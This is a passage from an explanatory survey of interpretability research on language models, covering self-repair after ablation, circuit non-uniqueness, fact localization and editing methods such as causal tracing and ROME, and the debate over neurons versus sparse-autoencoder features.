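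Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. One is the rescaling step that the formula for a transformer layer left out earlier. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If the right word had the score $L$ and the ablation changes the head's direct effect by $\Delta$, then, with no other part responding,

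$$\text{change in score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

If $L = 15$, $\Delta = -0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. Rescaling does this without any other component taking over the head's work. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially strongly, which is another reason to avoid it.

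The other mechanism works through neurons that counteract earlier parts of the network. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron among 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the words examined.

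The term "backup" therefore implies more design than there is. Rushing and Nanda note that GPT-2's backup heads also move names on ordinary text, with nothing switched off. They speculate that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing. They also point out that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to undergo repair.

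Circuit searches can often tolerate partial repair. They only have to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and parts differ so much in importance that an error of 30% or even 70% often won't change how a part is classified. Nearly complete repair, as with the name movers, makes an important part look unimportant.

### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network where nothing compensates for anything. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each part adds its own contribution to a score. Write $c_i(x)$ for the contribution of part $i$ on input $x$. Patching the part from a run on input $A$ into a run on input $B$ changes the score by

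$$c_i(A) - c_i(B)$$

while deleting the part changes it by

$$-c_i(B)$$

Patching measures how much the part's contribution differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how large that contribution is on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

Khemais's construction needs only two parts. Each contributes 1 on input $A$ and −0.5 on input $B$, and the network outputs "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. The table shows what happens on input $B$. The last row adds mean ablation, using the mean over the two inputs.

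| Intervention on part 1 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Patch from input $A$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Delete | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Replace with the mean | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | B |

The same holds for part 2. Together, the patching and ablation results show that each part can change the answer, but that the answer doesn't depend on any single part. A researcher who only patches will conclude that each part controls the answer, and one who only ablates will conclude that each is dispensable.

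A gap between the two methods is therefore not enough to show self-repair. The Chinchilla study and Rushing and Nanda provide stronger evidence because they also measured how the contributions of later parts changed after an ablation.

Real transformers don't fit the idealised model exactly. Deleting a head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, so the contributions aren't independent. Khemais trained small transformers and ran 39 ablations on them. The idealised model's predictions tended to be worse when this interaction was stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The theorem explains how patching and ablation can give different results, but it can't predict how much the results will differ in a large model.

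### Whether the circuit is unique

Wang and colleagues assumed that there was a single circuit to find for their task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

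Starting from the algorithm didn't identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could act as each gate, so that changing their activations had exactly the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 ways of matching gates to neurons that met this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

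Some of the 85 may be larger versions of others, because a subnetwork passes even if it contains superfluous parts. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. The totals for toy networks also may not carry over to language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, and a language model learns far more than four tasks.

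An exhaustive search is impossible for language models, so researchers use automated methods that return one circuit per run. The best known is ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023). It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and tests the connections between them one at a time. To test a connection, it replaces the activation passing along it with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. Each deletion affects the later tests, so where two routes form an OR gate, a small change in the prompts can decide which one stays.

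Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much this matters. In their main task, the model had to copy from a random sequence, so after "A B C D ... A B C" it should produce "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and in a fifth, control condition sampled them by their natural frequency. They ran three independent searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

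The circuits found for rare and common words differed slightly, but connections that appeared in only one condition were almost as useful in the others. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. This gap is statistically reliable, and a researcher who compared only the lists of connections could mistake it for a specialised mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections unique to one condition to a common core in the same model, the improvement in the other conditions was 97% of the improvement in that condition. Only 1 to 2% of these connections turned up in all three searches, so most of them were noise from the search.

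The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This shared core consists largely of induction heads working together with previous-token heads, as they do in GPT-2's circuit for names.

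### Whole nodes and single connections

A circuit's score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser and more common test keeps all outgoing connections of any node with at least one selected connection. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under the strict test and about 97% under the looser one, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model the difference was 22 points. Wang and colleagues kept or removed whole heads at each position, so their 87% comes from the looser kind of test. Even a correct list of important heads may not show which of their connections matter.

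To check that their tests would detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, switching off the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged only the copying, while switching off the MLP blocks in those layers damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules did use different parts of the model.

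In these six models, by contrast, the circuits the search found for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while those for different rules shared 21%, not far above the 14% expected from their size alone. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models built to have them. It has not been tested on two mechanisms that compete inside an ordinary language model.

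In a second set of 75 circuits, for choosing between "is" and "are", the connections also differed but were largely interchangeable between conditions. Neither experiment examined the insides of the components, so two circuits that share a head could still use different features within it.

### What carries over between models and prompts

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of their model, and again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer. But some of these heads attended to neither name, so the description of the name movers didn't fully apply. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a broader 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which followed the circuit for names through the training of Pythia models of different sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable while the components that carried it out fluctuated.

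The circuit also varies within one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the naming task and found that the circuits fell into families by template. A name mover could keep its role across templates while the signals inside it changed. This limits what a list of heads can establish about a computation, since different lists can implement the same computation and a given head can do the same job in different ways.

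For the naming task, there is better evidence for the steps (detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other) than for which heads carry them out. The 26 heads are one set that mostly carries out these steps in GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates. To get a more dependable list, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. They recommend at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more, though finding their 75 circuits for the copying task already took about 736 GPU-hours.

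## Recalling a fact: where it is traced and where it can be edited

In the naming task, the right answer is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. To continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a model has to supply a word that isn't in the prompt, so training must have left a link between the tower and the city somewhere in the weights. Researchers write such a fact as a subject (Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Paris). They can look for the link by tracing which activations carry the fact while the model answers, or by trying to change the link so that the model answers, for example, "Rome". For a while, it seemed obvious that both methods would locate the link in the same part of the network.

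### A handful of neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in single neurons. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks in text. Their version had 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Their method would work as follows for the Eiffel Tower.

1. Give the model a sentence with the city left blank and note the probability of "Paris".
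2. Raise one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps, and add up the changes in that probability, as estimated from the gradient. The total is the neuron's score.
3. Do this for every neuron, and keep those that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Repeat with other wordings of the same fact, and keep only the neurons that recur in most of them.

If $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of "Paris" when the activation is $w$, the score is

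$$\bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

As defined, then, it equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron alone to zero.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, most of them in the top layers. They largely set that number themselves by adjusting the cut-off in step 4 until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two with different relations shared 0.09.

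Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference. But a 29% reduction is far from forgetting, because if "Paris" started at a probability of 60%, it would still have about 43% and might well remain the model's first choice.

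The effect may not carry over to other models. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons in another language model, using the same kind of attribution to pick 20 neurons for each of 20 prompts. Zeroing them raised the probability of the right answer for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points, and noticeably lowered it for only one. The method also picked the same few neurons for quite different facts, which suggests that it had found neurons that influence many answers.

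### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) searches among larger units. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Eiffel Tower". The model no longer knows which subject the sentence is about, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
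3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back one saved state, at one position and one layer, and lets the model continue.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Paris" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps the states that can restore the fact.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject ("Tower", or a piece of it) after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect at this early site was a new finding. Restoring states just before the answer also had strong effects, which is unsurprising, since the answer has to pass through there.

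A restored state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so restoring it can't show whether MLP blocks or attention produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of each separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also froze the MLP blocks at that position in their corrupted state and found that restoring a low layer then had little effect. The effect of the low layers therefore depended on later MLP blocks processing the subject's name further. Freezing attention instead caused no similar loss.

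"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up properties of the subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. The paper also conjectures that any one of these middle blocks could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting one matrix

To test this account, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts in a single block. Their editing method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a table that returns a stored vector $v$ (the value) for an input vector $k$ (the key). Here the key is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over random texts that end in those words. For the value, an optimiser searches for an output of the block that makes the model answer "Rome"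 while its other expectations about the tower change as little as possible. If $k_*$ and $v_*$ are the new key and value, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how the keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia.

Suppose for simplicity that $C$ is the identity matrix. The output for any other key $k$ then changes by

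$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top k}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

For the tower's own key the fraction is 1, so the block returns exactly the new value. The output for a key at right angles to the tower's doesn't change, and a key with a fraction of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. An edit can therefore be specific to one subject even though it alters almost all of the roughly ten million weights in the matrix. The unit edited is the whole matrix, and the fact corresponds to a direction in its input.

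Across 10,000 test facts, ROME raised the share of desired answers from 22.2% to 99.8%. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so a successful rewrite is weak evidence by itself. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test that used false statements. In that test, ROME's edits held across other wordings and did not affect other subjects, while the older methods achieved only one or the other. They took this as confirmation that middle MLP blocks store facts.

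### Edits succeed in the wrong layers

Meng and colleagues had compared averages. If tracing finds where a particular fact is, then an edit to that fact should work better in the layers where its own trace is strong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They traced each fact by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, then used ROME to edit it in nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

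$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer.

Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, editing success and tracing strength were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

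Part of the reason could be that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals: erasing a fact, strengthening it, bringing back the answer the model had given under noise, and forcing the right answer when the subject was noisy. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty of room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped relatively more when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy subject, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use.

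Both results can hold because every block adds to the same residual stream. Suppose that the blocks in layers 5 and 17 each add 2 to the score of "Paris" and the block in layer 9 adds nothing. Tracing will point to layers 5 and 17. If an edit makes the block in layer 9 add 6 to the score of "Rome", the model will answer "Rome", which now scores 6 to 4 for "Paris", even though layers 5 and 17 still store the old fact. Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues still find the explanation puzzling, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, and researchers can't freely swap a transformer's layers without badly damaging the model.

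They think causal tracing addresses a different question from editing, and they don't conclude that it is wrong. Tracing is used to find where the model's activations carry the fact, while the aim in editing is to find where a change to the weights best alters the model's output. Tracing also helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

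But if the two questions are different, as this defence of tracing holds, a successful edit is no longer evidence that the traced place holds the fact. Meng and colleagues had offered their edits as that evidence. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares research on memory in brains and in language models, similarly cautions that a strong causal effect found by tracing may mark an important step in a distributed process, and not necessarily a place of storage.

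A fact can be edited where it is stored if the network is designed that way. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructed MLP blocks to store a given set of facts, then changed the facts by swapping in a new block. This corrected the target facts almost perfectly without side effects, while the best earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts. The experiment is a proof of concept, and training doesn't normally produce networks organized this way.

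### Single facts and shared skills

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, went further and argued that single facts can't be localized at all, though what many data items have in common can be. They first tested fidelity, which is whether a method finds the same place when the wording changes. They took 1,000 facts, had another model rewrite each prompt four times, and applied three localization methods to GPT-J.

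| Method | Unit | Overlap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | about 15 neurons | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing | top three layers | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | chain of components | 7.2% |

Their second test, of reliability, repeated the experiments that each method's inventors had offered as evidence. Doubling the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, but doubling those of randomly chosen neurons also raised it in 72.3%. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, and zeroing random ones lowered it in 82.6%. Edits to other layers worked about as well as edits to the layer ROME's inventors would choose. When the chains of components were run to recall the fact, they ranked the right answer first only 12.3% of the time.

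These results are damaging, but they don't show that facts have no location. GPT-J has more than 400,000 neurons, so two random sets of 15 would hardly ever share one, and an overlap of 37.3% is far above chance. For three layers out of 28, chance would give an overlap of about 11%, a third of what Huang and colleagues measured. The neuron test also counted only the direction of each change in probability, so a random neuron that lowers the probability slightly counts as much as one that halves it. Dai and colleagues' evidence was about the size of the change.

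Huang and colleagues also averaged the attribution scores over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages. When they split GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in two, the neurons selected from each half in Llama-2-7B overlapped by 96.4%, with 0.14% of all neurons selected. The comparison with 37.3% is uneven because an average over several hundred prompts will be steadier than the result for a single prompt, whatever the neurons do. Li and Subramani's measurements also show how much single examples vary, since few of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task recurred in others.

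A stable set of neurons also isn't necessarily where the skill is located. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected neurons of Llama-2-7B, and after ten passes through the training data the model solved 25.8% of the maths problems, compared with 5.3% when they trained an equally large random set. But the model still solved 25.1% when they set the selected neurons to zero and trained all the others. With a looser cut-off, which made the sets larger, training random neurons worked nearly as well as training selected ones (23.8% against 26.3%).

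The removal test is uninformative for maths, because without fine-tuning the model solved none of the problems, so its score couldn't fall. But removing the neurons selected for maths lowered the score by 37 points on a test of whether film reviews were positive. Removing those selected for programming lowered the score by 16 points on a test of recognising emotions in text and by only 8 on programming itself. Huang and colleagues therefore located a small group of neurons that many tasks depend on, which is a weaker finding than a separate group for each capability.

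### Paths through the layers

Recalling a fact may require several layers in sequence, rather than a single layer or the whole network. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such sequences in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,000 facts per model and worked only on the tokens of each fact's subject.

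First they found the layer by which the model has done all the necessary processing of the subject. For the Eiffel Tower's location, one would take the vectors at the tower's name after some layer and feed them unchanged into all later layers at the same position. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer after which the model still answers "Paris" when this is done. On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as layer 20.

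Next they removed layers before that point. They ran the model on a second landmark that is in another city and has the same number of tokens in its name. They passed the tower's vectors into a later layer and gave the skipped layers the other landmark's activations. They kept the longest jump that still produced "Paris" and searched for the next one from there. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vectors as a step, so recalling a fact usually takes several layers. But "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, since 78.6% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of Llama's.

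For some facts, later tokens have to read the subject at earlier points along the path as well as at its end. When Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers the finished vectors but replaced everything earlier with the other subject's activations, Llama lost the right answer for 44.5% of the facts.

Most facts had more than one path. When the search could use the full depth of the network, it found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path worked with the end of the other. Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model ever uses the deeper paths when nobody intervenes.

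The position of an alternative path also depends on the experiment. Giving the skipped layers a copy of the tower's latest vectors, instead of another landmark's, left the alternative paths in Llama about as long but moved their average end from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7. The number of layers needed to recall a fact is therefore a more reliable result than which layers they are.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit may succeed because it interferes with a necessary stage of processing, wherever the knowledge is stored. That fits edits on the main path, but it is harder to reconcile with Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME worked in nearly every layer they tried, including layer 25 of 28. If a strong enough edit outweighs the stored fact, that would also explain those cases.

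### Whether any neurons belong to one fact

A set of neurons would be specific to the Eiffel Tower's location if switching them off made the model lose that fact but keep similar ones, such as the city of the Louvre. Shone and Dunlap revisited the question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. Many earlier studies described neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap instead examined what each neuron adds to the model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

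They found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This agrees with the BERT result, where changing the four or so neurons linked to a fact only modestly lowered the probability of the right answer. Most of the many neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, in line with the post's wider finding that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. On this account, the Eiffel Tower's location would depend on neurons for concepts such as Paris, France or famous buildings, and a researcher could read the fact from these neurons even though no single one contains it.

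Neurons of this kind serve other facts too. One neuron in layer 28 adds the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Dai and colleagues had already found that facts with the same relation share some neurons, but these two facts have little in common except the answer. Switching off enough neurons to remove one fact will therefore probably weaken others. An edit like ROME's can avoid some of that damage because it responds to a particular combination of activations, but it may leave the old fact in the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested on hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

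## Neurons or learned features as the unit in large models

Shone and Dunlap's view that single neurons are readable contradicts what most researchers in the field believed until recently. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers usually attributed this to superposition and trained a second network to find better units. In 2026, several groups challenged both the explanation and the remedy.

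### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a network has to represent three concepts, rain, chess and Portugal, with only two neurons. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane of the two activations, at 120 degrees to the other two.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Portugal | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The directions have clear meanings, but the individual neurons don't, because neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to two of them. To detect chess, a later part of the network can multiply the two activations by the numbers in the chess row and add the results. For a text about chess, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. For a text about rain or Portugal, it gives −0.5, which becomes zero in a later neuron that cuts off negative sums.

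The arrangement fails when concepts appear together. If a text is about both rain and chess, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, and if it is about all three, the activations cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if each concept is rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. It also works better in large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, and such directions barely interfere with each other.

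### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It turns a vector of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and then turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. The weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, which minimises

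$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. In the example, the penalty for the chess vector is $1\lambda$ if the dictionary has a direction for chess. Building the vector from directions along the two neurons takes 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, so the penalty is $1.37\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training tends towards the dictionary with the chess direction. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest activations, so that an average of, for example, 32 features are active per token.

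### Tracing one answer

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder approximates part of that computation by predicting an MLP block's output vector from its input vector, using a few features from a large dictionary. It can therefore replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can also add to the outputs of later blocks.

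Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and each connection gives the amount one feature contributed to another or to the score of the answer. These contributions add up only if everything between the nodes is linear, so researchers freeze the nonlinear steps at the values they took on this prompt, including how much each head attended to each position and the divisor in the rescaling step. A feature's contribution is then its activation times the gradient of whatever it feeds into.

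In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the study in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's own neurons as nodes. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories in the Anthropic study, although the model and units differed.

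To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant. This changed the model's first choice for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions of this type.

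The graph covers only part of the computation. Another 234 neurons passed the cut-off but belong to none of the six groups, and Arora and colleagues excluded 12 more by hand. Because they froze the attention, the graph can show what information the heads carried from "Dallas" but not why they attended to it. Graphs built from transcoders have a further gap because a transcoder's output never quite equals the output of the block it replaces. Researchers add the difference back as an error term, which contributes to the answer but has no interpretation.

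These reconstruction errors can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 10% of the training computing power for GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder at one layer. A graph of a whole answer needs such replacements in many layers at once. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model.

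### Splitting and absorption

The example with rain and chess assumed that concepts usually appear alone. When concepts always appear together, a dictionary that misdescribes them can have the lowest penalty. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and a text about a dog activates both with strength 1. With one feature for each concept, the penalty on this text is $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt 2$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Training will tend to produce this combined "dog" feature, plus an "animal" feature that is active for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this absorption. A search for texts about animals that used the "animal" feature would miss all the dogs, even though the model represents dogs as animals.

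Splitting has a similar cause. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature such as "animal" can split into separate features for dogs, horses and fish, each active on fewer texts. At the extreme, a dictionary could contain one feature for every example in the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model, and the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion. They checked the directions of the extra features and concluded that most were splits of existing ones.

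In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presented dictionary size as a useful "knob". A small dictionary gives a coarse, easily understood view, while a large one reveals finer properties. The researcher who sets the size therefore helps decide what counts as one unit.

### Finding a known variable

Despite these faults, features could be better units than neurons in practice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on variables that researchers had defined in advance. One variable is whether there is a 1 to carry when adding two-digit numbers, as there is in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a set of units holds this variable, copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that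 produce the predicted answer.

The methods were all trained on the predicted answers, but they differ in which units they can choose from. One learned which coordinates of the activation vector to swap, another learned which autoencoder features to swap, and the third, distributed alignment search, learned new directions. The table gives average scores over the layers tested.

| Variable and model | Learned directions | Coordinates | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
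|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma-2-2B | 95 | 89 | 76 | 62 |
| Position of the right choice, Gemma-2-2B | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| The carried 1, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |

Autoencoder features did no better overall than plain coordinates, and they did clearly worse on multiple-choice questions. The learned directions scored highest on most variables, but not on the carried 1. In Gemma-2-2B they scored 31% on it, slightly below the coordinates' 33%. Every method scored low on this variable, possibly because these models don't add by carrying.

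Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but most of them belong to the residual stream, not the hidden layer of an MLP block. Nothing in a transformer's design makes a single coordinate of the residual stream more meaningful than a mixture of several. The result therefore reflects worse on autoencoders, whose features should easily beat an arbitrary choice of axes, but it isn't evidence that MLP neurons are good units. The success of distributed alignment search is also of limited use to someone who wants to discover what a model computes, because the user must specify the variable beforehand.

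### Circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested MLP neurons on a task where the model must choose the verb that agrees with the subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They selected the neurons with the highest attribution scores and used mean ablation to test whether these were sufficient and necessary for the difference between the two verbs' scores.

Earlier studies had found that circuits of autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why this comparison was biased against neurons. The first is that it treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons, although each coordinate already mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. When they used the activations inside the block instead, neuron circuits of about the same quality were around 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the block applies its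 nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status there.

The other reason is the attribution method. Most studies use averaged gradients, which are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues froze the model's nonlinear steps before computing the gradient, as in an attribution graph. This takes one pass instead of ten. With this method, about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B came close to a perfect score on both tests, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of features from Llama Scope. The comparison gave the features an advantage, because a feature circuit could include the autoencoder's error term as a unit.

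A small number of units doesn't guarantee an explanation that a person can follow. When Arora and colleagues selected individual connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to keep 80% of the effect. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The 2026 case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that superposition was mostly a misreading. The essay carries weight partly because Cammarata helped build the original case for superposition. The standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in that network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this as a sign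 that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

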